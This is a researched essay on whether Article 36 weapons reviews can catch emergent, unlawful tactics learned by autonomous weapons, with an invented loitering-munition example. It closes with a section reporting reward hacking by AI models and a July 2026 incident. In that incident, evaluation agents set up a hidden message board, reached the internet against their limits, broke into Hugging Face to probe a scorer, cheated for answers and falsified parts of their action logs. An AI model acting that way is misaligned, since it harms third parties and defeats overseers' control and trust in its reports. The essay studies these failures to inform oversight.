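# Can weapons reviews detect emergent engagement strategies before fielding?

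## What are a weapons review and an emergent engagement strategy?

A weapons review is an examination a State makes, before its forces use a new weapon, to determine whether they could use it lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions requires the treaty's parties to make this examination, so it is also called an Article 36 review. An emergent engagement strategy is a way of choosing, timing or carrying out attacks that a system developed by optimising its objective, and that its makers neither specified nor expected. Armed forces now want weapons whose behaviour comes partly from machine learning, which can produce such strategies. If a strategy is unlawful, a State would hope to detect it in the review and its supporting trials, before anyone gets hurt.

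Most of the weapons in question are autonomous. The U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), treats a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and point out that it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, which forces have had for decades. None of these requires machine learning. Emergent strategies are a concern for a narrower group of weapons, those whose choice of target, timing or approach comes from training.

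### The rules of targeting

Any use of force in war must satisfy three rules, which the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) holds also apply to military uses of AI. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and, where several targets offer a similar military advantage, to pick the one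 that endangers civilians least.

All three depend on circumstances. A strike on a vehicle that is lawful on an empty road can be unlawful in a market, so a reviewer who knows only the warhead's effects and accuracy does not yet know much about whether a self-directing weapon will comply with the law.

### Three processes called "review"

Wood and Hamilton (2026) observe in *Winning by the Rules* that "review" covers several distinct processes, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

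The legal review concerns whether forces could lawfully use the weapon at all. The United States, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds that the reviewing body need not take any particular form. It can be a standing committee, a single ministry official or, in principle, a commander in the field with a legal adviser. Reviewers need not be engineers, but they must understand the training process, test results and computer modelling well enough to judge them, so in practice they rely on technical experts. For weapons that use AI, Buchan places a heavy burden on those experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may impose conditions, such as defensive use only, use only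 in stable surroundings, or direct human control throughout. If no condition is adequate, the reviewer may conclude that forces cannot use the weapon.

Some States add a senior policy review. Under the U.S. Department of Defense directive, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A similar group of three must approve it again before fielding, its release to forces for operational use. Several kinds of system are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships by shooting at incoming objects, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process in cases of urgent military need. The approving officials must verify that the legal review is complete and that the weapon meets requirements beyond legality, such as a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of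 human judgment over the use of force". A weapon could therefore pass its legal review and still be refused approval. The details may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026, though no reissued text appears to have been published by early December.

The third process is test and evaluation, the live and simulated trials that establish what a weapon does and where its limits lie. The American directive requires these trials to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but its glossary does not define the phrase. Testers supply evidence but do not rule on legality, and Wood and Hamilton note that the legal and policy reviews both draw on the same evidence. If the trials never produced the situation in which the weapon does something unlawful, neither the lawyer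 nor the under secretary will see evidence of the problem, and adding another layer of approval will not supply it.

### Written rules and learned ones

A conventional automatic weapon follows rules written by a programmer, such as to attack an object if its radar return matches a certain pattern and it lies inside a certain area on the map. The rules may be bad, but a reviewer can read them and ask the programmer what each one is for.

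When a system is instead trained on a score, its developers write an objective function, a formula that turns performance into a single number, and a learning algorithm searches for the model that does best on that number. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with the picture puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, where the algorithm searches for the model least likely to be wrong about whether a tile contains a given object. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most for tactics, the system acts, usually in a simulation, and receives a score for the outcome. The algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, to make actions that led to high scores more likely, and repeats the process many times. The result is a learned policy, a rule that maps what the system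 senses to what it does. No one wrote this rule, and it exists only in the weights, which sometimes number in the billions.

A reviewer can learn very little from reading those weights. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network acts as it does. Buchan argues that even if a weapon distinguishes combatants from civilians very well in tests, its compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement" without a technical explanation for that performance. Test results can also become outdated quickly. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to the data or the training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly.

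The score itself is the other source of trouble. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues, who had collected around 60 such cases, attribute the fault to the specification rather than the algorithm. A weaker algorithm might never have found this solution, and so might have ended up closer to what the designers wanted.

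They also count the training environment as part of the specification. One simulated robot was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its task was based on a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. They think such an assumption is more often a detail the designer never thought of than a deliberate choice.

Some surprises are welcome. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, astonished human experts and was a very good move. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped block and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. Emergent engagement strategies pose the same problem, because they include both specification gaming and tactics that are unexpected, lawful and exactly what a commander would have asked for. A tester who sees a strange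 tactic score well has to decide which kind it is, but can't tell from the score.

### An invented example: the fuel lorries

In this invented example, a State develops loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area and then dive onto a target with a warhead. The munitions will fly in groups to attack truck-mounted rocket launchers. The developers train the group in simulation and score it on rocket launches prevented per munition used, which rewards results and discourages waste. They also allow attacks on support vehicles, because a truck full of spare rockets is a useful target.

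Launchers are hard to destroy because their crews hide them and put out decoys. Suppose that destroying one takes four munitions and prevents eight further launches, or two per munition. Destroying a fuel lorry at a roadside filling station takes one munition, and without its load three launchers stay in their hiding places for the day, leaving six rockets unfired between them. Because attacking a lorry prevents six launches per munition instead of two, the algorithm shifts the learned policy towards the lorries over many thousands of simulated battles. Eventually the munitions fly past launchers in plain view to wait over the filling stations.

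An officer watching the results might well take this for a surprising but strong move, like AlphaGo's move 37. Attacking an enemy's supplies is an old and often lawful practice, and a lorry that carries fuel to rocket launchers is probably a military objective. But the strikes happen at filling stations, and a real station has drivers queueing, people in the shop and a lot of fuel underground, so the expected civilian harm could easily be excessive. The duty of precaution is a reason to hit the same lorry later, on open road, but the learned policy strikes at the station because a parked lorry is easier to hit. Distinction may also be in doubt if the lorries that supply the launchers look like those that supply civilians.

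Training revealed none of this because the simulation represented a station as a point on a road where lorries stop, with no civilians there. Strikes on stations therefore recorded no civilian deaths, and the tactic looked harmless as well as effective. Even a heavy penalty for civilian deaths in the score would have changed nothing. The tactic is arguably specification gaming as Krakovna and colleagues define it, though a less obvious case than the flipped block, because the munitions really do prevent launches. The tactic fails the other part of the purpose, which was to avoid killing the people at the pumps and which nobody wrote into the score or built into the simulation.

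### Malfunction, misidentification and operator error

In the invented case, the munition strikes the filling station because training rewarded striking lorries at stations. The hardware works, the classifier correctly labels the lorry, and the operator has followed the manual. A munition could also hit a filling station because of a malfunction, such as a jammed control fin that makes it fall short of its target, or a misidentified target, such as a fuel lorry that the image classifier takes for a launcher. Or an operator might draw the search area around the wrong stretch of road.

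The difference matters for testing, because this weapon would get a perfect score in a trial that shows the classifier thousands of vehicles and counts its mistakes. It also matters for scale. A jammed fin affects one munition, whereas every munition with this learned policy will tend to do the same thing wherever it finds a lorry at a station. That regularity may also matter for the legal review. Article 36 covers a "method of warfare", which Buchan describes as the structural use of a weapon, in contrast to the particular tactics that troops adopt on the battlefield. A preference trained into a whole stock of munitions looks closer to structural use than a single pilot's choice does, but this is debatable.

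Official vocabulary fits the case only loosely. The U.S. Department of Defense directive defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Strikes on filling stations would presumably qualify. The directive's definition of "failure" lists many causes, including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list is expressly open-ended, but it does not mention learned tactics. A lorry at a filling station is hardly an unanticipated situation, although nobody anticipated the weapon's response to it.

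An emergent strategy can arise before or after fielding. Buchan associates the phrase "emergent behaviour" with systems that keep acquiring knowledge throughout their lives. This in-service learning, a change in the weapon's learned behaviour after fielding, is the harder problem. Lundgren and Wood think that systems which learn in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that permissible fielding requires. The lorry tactic needs no in-service learning, because it was already in the learned policy when the developers froze it, before the legal review began.

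There was therefore a tactic to find, and the question of whether weapons reviews can detect emergent strategies before fielding has two parts. The first is technical and asks whether developers, testers and lawyers could have found the tactic in time, given how few situations any trial can sample and how far a simulation may differ from a real road. The second is whether the State, or anyone working for it, was to blame for not having looked. Answering the first does not settle the second. If a cheap trial with a few simulated motorists would have exposed the tactic, leaving it out is hard to excuse. If no affordable trial would have exposed it, the complaint is instead about the decision to field a weapon that nobody could predict well enough. The ICRC (2026) wants to remove States' discretion over that decision through a new treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects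 people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

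## What does Article 36 oblige a State to find out?

Article 36 is a single sentence. It covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption", and requires a party to Additional Protocol I to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or any other international law that binds that State. The drafters left the key terms undefined. Government experts discussed the automation of the battlefield before the negotiations, as Goussac and Liivoja recount in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), but the text does not settle whether a State must look for tactics that a weapon arrives at on its own. The answer depends on how one reads a few ordinary words.

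### The words of the article

"Study, development, acquisition or adoption" covers a weapon's whole path into service. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), published by the ICRC, advises a State that makes its own weapons to review them at the concept stage, again while engineers build and test prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A State that buys weapons must do its own review before the purchase, and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another State's. Buchan thinks the review can be light during study, should usually be more intensive during development, and may be "more streamlined" at adoption if the weapon has already passed.

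That sequence suits a rifle better than it suits the loitering munitions in the fuel-lorry example. At the study stage there is no learned policy to examine, although a reviewer could already ask what the score rewards and whether the simulation contains any civilians. The lorry tactic appears only in training, and if training continued after the main review, a streamlined check at adoption could easily miss it. If a State buys the weapon, the manufacturer may hold most of the performance data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can obstruct its release.

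"New" means new to the State, so a design used abroad for decades still needs a review. A weapon also counts as new after a change that alters its function, so one that learns in service may need another review.

A "weapon" includes more than its explosive part. Buchan finds that States review whole weapon systems, and cites the view of the Netherlands and Switzerland that a targeting sensor installed in a missile should be reviewed with the missile. He regards all of Israel's Iron Dome as one weapon system because one uninterrupted process identifies an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land and launches an interceptor. A learned policy that chooses a munition's targets is surely as integral to the weapon as a sensor is. "Means" covers equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), whom Buchan quotes, include surveillance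 systems that process information for targeting. Software that only recommended filling stations as targets to a human pilot would therefore probably need a review too.

Because Article 36 covers prohibitions "in some or all circumstances", the reviewer has to work out where lawful use ends for most weapons. Some, such as poison, are unlawful in all circumstances. The reviewer first looks for a treaty or customary rule against that specific weapon, and then applies the general rules. Distinction, proportionality and precautions are awkward to apply in a review, since a commander normally applies them to a particular attack. Lawand and colleagues consider them relevant to the extent that the weapon's characteristics, expected use and foreseeable effects show whether forces could use it lawfully in foreseeable situations. Vestner and Borgesano, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War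 Algorithms* (2025), argue that these rules belong in the review whenever a system carries out targeting assessments itself. This seems right for the munitions, because the commander who launches them does not know which lorry they will attack, where they will attack it, or who will be standing next to it.

### Normal or expected use

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Additional Protocols, which Lawand and colleagues quote, limits the Article 36 duty to a weapon's "normal or expected use". States are "not required to foresee or analyse all possible misuses", because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. A soldier can fire an accurate rifle at a civilian, for example, and a reviewer who counted that against the rifle would have to reject every rifle. The commentary does not bind States, but *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015),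 a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the standard as generally accepted.

There is less agreement about how much of the expected use must be lawful. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore prohibited, unless forces can use it lawfully in all normal or expected circumstances. Boulanin reports that Germany's reviewers look for a "sufficiently broad range" of meaningful operational scenarios in which Germany could use the weapon lawfully. Suppose a State expects to fly the lorry-hunting munitions over both empty desert and farmland with villages. Under the German approach, lawful use in the desert might be enough to justify the purchase. Under the ICRC's, the reviewer must examine the farmland too, and the State must give up its plan to fly there if the reviewer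 cannot clear it. Both approaches could end with the same restriction.

The phrase "expected use" also does not specify whose expectation counts. This hardly mattered for most weapons in 1987, because the people using a weapon decided what to attack with it, and their plans were a good guide to what it would hit. Plans are a worse guide for the munitions, which are meant to hunt rocket launchers but wait over filling stations.

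### Is the tactic expected use, a method of warfare or misuse?

A reviewer who missed the lorry tactic might defend the omission by calling the tactic misuse, since the developers did not want strikes on crowded filling stations and no officer ordered them. Anticipating every perverse solution an optimiser might find also looks as open-ended as anticipating every crime a soldier might commit, and under the commentary States need not attempt tasks of that kind.

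The argument about open-endedness has some force, but "misuse" is the wrong word when the operator has followed the manual. It would be fair if a reviewer had approved the munitions for open desert only and a commander launched them over a town. The reason for exempting misuse from review does not apply here either. Any soldier can turn any rifle on civilians, so that possibility does not help a reviewer decide whether to accept a particular rifle. The lorry tactic, however, belongs to one learned policy, and a policy trained with motorists in the simulation and a penalty for killing them might not have had it. Boulanin similarly contrasts a rifle or a sword, whose target a combatant determines, with an automated weapon, whose lawful use depends mainly on whether the system itself functions in accordance with the targeting rules. He also wants reviewers to consider programming errors and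 cyber-attacks, and it would be strange to require that while exempting the weapon's behaviour when its software works.

The tactic may instead be a method of warfare that needs its own review. Lawand and colleagues give this some support, because they extend the review to how forces will use a weapon under their "doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement, operating procedures and counter-measures". Waiting over filling stations is a tactic in the everyday sense, but it is harder to fit under the narrower definition that Buchan takes from the Netherlands and Switzerland. That definition covers only structural use, and his examples are as broad as high-altitude bombing and attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones. The munitions' use of group attacks therefore needs a review under either definition, but their targeting of filling stations is about as specific as the battlefield tactics that Buchan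 excludes.

The article's verbs are a bigger problem for this reading than the word "method". A State studies, develops, acquires or adopts a method, and it can hardly adopt one that none of its officials knows about. Lawand and colleagues likewise have in mind tactics that somebody laid down. The reading works better once someone has discovered the tactic. If an officer notices the strikes on filling stations and the armed forces keep the tactic because it works, the State has arguably adopted a new method and should review it. But the reading gives nobody a reason to look for the tactic in the first place. It would also have little effect in the United States, which, according to Buchan, reviews weapons and weapon systems but not methods more generally.

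The tactic probably falls within the weapon's normal or expected use. The State uses the munitions by launching groups of them over enemy territory to find launchers and support vehicles. The tactic is how they perform in that use, and reviewers have always had to consider performance, whether or not anyone predicted it. If trials of a new shell showed that it scattered fragments twice as far as its designers had calculated, the reviewer would have to work with the larger radius. Roads, lorries and filling stations are also part of the surroundings in which the State means to use the munitions. The ICRC reasons similarly. Because a reviewer has to be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances and manner of use, the ICRC infers that people must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon does.

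This reading has a limit, because Lawand and colleagues write of foreseeable effects and situations. A State may not have to find a strategy that appears only under a very unusual combination of weather, terrain and enemy behaviour. Vestner and Borgesano accept that States need not foresee every misuse, but argue that they must apply "higher diligence" to systems with learning capabilities, because the outcomes of learning can be unpredictable. The text of Article 36 does not set a higher standard for such systems, so this is better read as an argument about what a careful review involves than as settled law.

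The limit gives the State little help in the lorry example. The developers had allowed attacks on support vehicles, so some strikes were always going to happen wherever such vehicles stop. A reviewer could have asked what a munition does when civilians are standing near a support vehicle, without predicting that the munitions would learn to wait over filling stations. The law on individual attacks provides a close parallel. According to the ICRC, a commander may not activate an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes, or without knowing which other objects could trigger them. A commander in the field is unlikely to find this out alone, so the information has to come from the review and the trials behind it.

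The ICRC takes a stricter view of swarms, and if it is right, a reviewer could refuse the munitions without discovering the tactic. It warns that complex swarms may show emergent behaviours, which a commander could know only as probabilities that depend on the inputs the swarm is expected to meet. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a weapon, and concludes that swarms of this kind based on machine learning would likely be indiscriminate by nature. But knowing only probabilities does not in itself make a weapon indiscriminate. Gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land in a given place, and they can still fire lawfully because someone has measured the spread and they can plan around it. The problem with the swarm is that nobody may have measured its probabilities well enough, in enough of the places where it will fly, for a commander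 to rely on them.

### Does the article require tests?

Article 36 requires a State to "determine" something but does not mention tests. On a minimal reading, a State complies if its lawyer studies the manufacturer's documents and reaches a reasoned conclusion. Vestner and Borgesano write only that tests and empirical evidence "may contribute" to legal evaluations. Lawand and colleagues go a little further and recommend that the reviewing authority have the power to order any tests or experiments it needs. Their guide is advice, but some practice supports it. A U.S. Army regulation they cite requires a weapon's developer to run experiments when the reviewing lawyer asks for them.

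Boulanin argues that nobody can settle the legal questions about an autonomous weapon without thoroughly examining the evidence, including the manufacturer's documentation, the forces' plan for using the weapon, and reports of independent and unbiased tests. Goussac and Liivoja hold that a review requires a full understanding of the weapon, including the ability to foresee its effects in normal or expected use.

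These positions are closer than they seem, because the evidence needed for a determination depends on the weapon. A drawing and a medical opinion may be enough for a new bayonet, and a reviewer can read a weapon's targeting rules if they are written down. But no document describes the munitions' lorry tactic, because nobody wrote it, so a reviewer who relied on documents alone would be assessing what the developers intended. Although Article 36 contains no separate duty to test, a State can therefore hardly fulfil its duty to make a determination about a weapon like this one without testing it.

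Article 36 does not specify how much testing is enough. Boulanin points out that if a trial shows a weapon recognising a lawful target 80 per cent of the time, whether this is acceptable depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. In 2015 he reported that there was no reliable way to test weapons with advanced autonomous features. Article 36 makes no exception for expense, but he thought cost was perhaps the most fundamental obstacle, particularly for States that buy their weapons off the shelf.

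Article 36 also provides no rule for the reviewer who has looked and still cannot tell whether use of the weapon "would" be prohibited. The burden that Buchan places on technical experts in effect resolves the doubt against the weapon, and so does the ICRC's insistence on predictability. Both are reasonable ways to give the article some effect, but a State that resolved the doubt in the weapon's favour could reply that the text does not forbid doing so.

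### What a reviewer can decide

A reviewer can approve the weapon, approve it with restrictions, ask for design changes, or refuse it. Lawand and colleagues want restrictions written into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where commanders will see them. If the reviewer finds the weapon prohibited, they conclude that the State should, as a matter of law, stop developing or buying it. Domestic procedures do not always make the reviewer's decision binding. Boulanin reports that Germany's steering group makes recommendations. The Swedish reviewing body's decisions are not legally binding, and the agency that submitted the weapon can appeal to the government. Goussac and Liivoja hold that a finding of illegality should override any advice in favour of the weapon, but that officials remain free to reject a lawful weapon on other grounds.

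Restrictions work best when tests have revealed a pattern and the commander controls the conditions that matter. Buchan, drawing on Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders (2023), imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but is far less accurate at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist, and they can choose not to deploy the vehicle in bad weather.

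An instruction not to attack lorries at filling stations would achieve much less, because the commander does not choose the munitions' targets. The restriction would have to apply to something the commander does control, such as the area and hour of launch, or the developers would have to build it into the munitions. Nobody would think to impose it until someone had noticed the tactic. The ICRC recommends a blanket restriction that confines autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Under that restriction, the lorry tactic would kill no motorists even if it went unnoticed for years. It would also considerably limit the weapons' military use, since the roads that supply rocket launchers generally also serve the people who live along them.

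### Who is bound and who complies

Over 170 States are parties to Additional Protocol I, but very few are known to review their weapons. Boulanin counted 12 to 15 known review mechanisms among 174 parties in 2015. A year later, the British campaign group Article 36 put the number at fewer than 30 States in its briefing paper *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Buchan says fewer than 20, citing *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist. These counts cover only what is publicly known, and nobody seems to have a good recent one. Even the highest would leave more than four-fifths of the parties without a known process. Boulanin suggests that some of these States may be unaware of the duty or lack the money and expertise, and that others may trust the countries that sell them weapons to have done the review. Article 36 of the Protocol does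 not allow a State to rely on the seller in this way.

States outside the treaty would have the same duty only if it were also part of customary international law, which arises when States generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Buchan explains that this is hard to establish because nearly every State has joined the Protocol, leaving little evidence of what States would do without it. Courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and the idea of assessing new weapons goes back to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But most parties do not appear to comply, and among non-parties only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews. The United States has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel describes reviews as the best way for a State to ensure that it uses only lawful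 means of warfare, but does not call them a customary duty.

Some writers derive a duty for all States from more general obligations. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) describes Article 36 as codifying an existing customary duty to implement legal rules in good faith. The ICRC relies on Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, under which States must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war. Buchan accepts that this obliges every State to review a weapon before fielding it, but finds this duty narrower than Article 36's because it covers only the law of war and does not apply during study and development. A State bound only by the narrower duty would still have to ask about the fuel lorries, because strikes that kill motorists out of proportion to the military gain violate the law of war. But it could wait until the munitions were finished, when correcting the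 training would cost far more.

Outsiders can seldom check how well a State has done any of this because reviews tend to be secret. Buchan reports scepticism about whether some States perform them rigorously or at all. According to Lawand and colleagues, parties must share their review procedures with one another on request but need not share their findings. In 2006, however, most American review reports were unclassified and open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and Sweden's fell under its own law on public access. Both countries could still withhold sensitive material.

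### Can national reviews carry this weight?

The campaign group Article 36 does not think national weapons reviews are enough. It objects that only States already considering whether to acquire an autonomous weapon will review it, with no international oversight or agreed standard. It expects narrow readings of the law and inconsistent results, and finds a lack of evidence that reviews have ever kept a problematic weapon out of service. It also doubts that small teams of mostly lawyers can assess such complex systems, or that they should in effect decide the future of warfare. The group wants a treaty prohibiting weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks.

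In the 1970s, some States proposed an international body to assess new weapons, but the idea won little support, according to Goussac and Liivoja. *The Review of Weapons in Accordance with Article 36* (McClelland, 2003) explains that each State would instead monitor weapons against its own obligations. Goussac and Liivoja defend this system as a potent safeguard, provided that States adapt their reviews to AI and are open about how they conduct them. They concede that national reviews do not replace international regulation. The ICRC likewise calls robust reviews essential but not sufficient.

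The group's point about missing evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a weapon that lawyers stopped early would usually leave no public trace. The lack of evidence is therefore about equally consistent with a review system that works and one that does not. The group's complaint about oversight is much harder to answer, since a State could report a completed review without ever having looked for the lorry tactic, and no other State would be able to tell. A treaty would help by setting a common standard and ruling out some weapons altogether. But if it prohibited weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, someone would still have to establish whether a particular batch of munitions was predictable. Unless the treaty also created an international inspectorate, that would be a national reviewer relying on test results.

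## How have unexpected strategies come to light so far?

States keep most weapons reviews secret, and no review that caught an emergent engagement strategy appears to have become public. The best-documented unexpected strategies come from research simulators and from tests of AI models that carry no weapons. These cases are still useful because they usually show when each strategy was noticed and whether a metric or a person revealed it.

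### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored 1 while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker saw any of them. The seekers scored the reverse. The seekers could not move at the start of each round, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them so that the other team could not move them, but earned nothing for doing so.

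Six strategies appeared in turn, each in response to the one before. The counts below show how many episodes, or rounds of the game, had been played since training began.

| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get into the forts | About 100 million |
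| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the forts on top of boxes | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Surfing was possible because agents in the simulation could push themselves along whether or not they were touching the ground. A seeker that used a locked ramp to get on top of a box could therefore grab the box and ride it across the arena. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts but not surfing. Baker and colleagues had thought that locking the ramps would be the last stage, because it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. In its own post about the experiment, *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI acknowledged that the team did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

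If Baker and colleagues had stopped training at 200 million episodes, they would have seen four strategies, then a long period without a new one, and could reasonably have concluded that there were no more. A weapons reviewer who finds no problems in one version of a learned policy therefore learns little about a version trained for longer. A trial run of the training that uses less computation may not help either. When the team had the algorithm process much less experience before each adjustment, the agents did not reach the stage of locking the ramps within the episodes allowed.

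Baker and colleagues found the strategies during training, apparently by watching the agents play, and then tracked them by measuring how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. The reward was a poor guide. The hiders' score kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders ran out of time to lock them all. Surfing appeared in the measurements only as a slight rise in box movement, and a tester who had not seen the agents surf would have been unlikely to guess the strategy from that rise. The team also expected that watching would become intractable as simulated environments grew, and that good statistics would be difficult and costly to design.

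They found that the agents were very good at exploiting small inaccuracies in the simulator. Some hiders left the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. Benson (2019), in the online magazine Inverse, reports that agents also removed ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at certain angles. A person who sees a ramp disappear through a wall knows at once that something is wrong. The lorry strikes in the invented example would be harder to spot, because nothing about them is physically odd.

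### Head-on gun attacks

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest in simulated air combat between F-16 fighters. The contest was meant to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). Eight teams had spent less than a year training their agents. The winning agent, from a small Maryland company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

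Heron's agent won by turning straight towards its opponent, firing its gun and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* explains that during training, pilots normally may not face off like this or come within 500 feet of each other. The rule prevents accidents, but it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very short range may fly into the debris. It is a training rule, and breaking it does not violate the law of war.

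Heron probably knew about the tactic before the audience did. Janes' *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* reports that the company analysed its agent's flight patterns and held debriefs after missions. It is less clear whether the tactic surprised Heron, so it may not be emergent in the strict sense. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which entered a rival agent, calls the manoeuvre difficult and untypical of fighter pilots, and treats it as something the AI learned on its own.

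Reviewers could not have identified the tactic as a problem from the score. It produced 213 kills for 16 losses against the other agents, and the human pilot never fired a shot, even though he had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the head-on attacks. People recognised the tactic as strange because they knew how pilots train. To recognise the problem with the lorry tactic, a viewer would need different knowledge and would have to ask who else is present when a filling station is struck.

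The AI's 213 victories in the simulator could not show whether the head-on attack was a discovery about air combat or an exploit of that simulator. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, as describing "peculiar behaviors" and saying that the AI might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered. The article adds that a machine in a simulation has perfect information, which it would not have in a real battle. DARPA planned to continue the work on actual aircraft.

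### Current models and the July 2026 incident

AI developers usually call specification gaming "reward hacking" when a trained system does it. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for it by monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the cheating it catalogued to misalignment, on the grounds that the models were aware that users would not want it and did it anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

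The most serious known case began during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Agents that were supposed to work alone on isolated computers set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

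That motive is easier to understand given that most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They expected the scorer to check how they had found the answer and reject it if they had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack did not improve their scores, and anyone looking only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect it.

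The attack rate also depends heavily on which agents are counted. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack, or 58 per cent. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The behaviour was also concentrated in tasks the models had failed to solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. A test with only solvable tasks might have shown very little of this behaviour. For a weapon, the equivalent might be a mission with no launcher within reach, and testers who always provided a launcher would not learn what the munitions do without one.

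In late May, well before the attack, one team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and several instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related outage in early July did not know what this meant. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and the evaluations resumed. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. People had noticed a warning sign more than seven weeks before the automatic alert, but the observation did not reach those who needed it. Testers, lawyers and approving officials could fail in the same way, particularly if they work in separate organisations and the tester regards an odd tactic as a curiosity.

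Some of the evidence was unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. The transcripts were also so long and numerous that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

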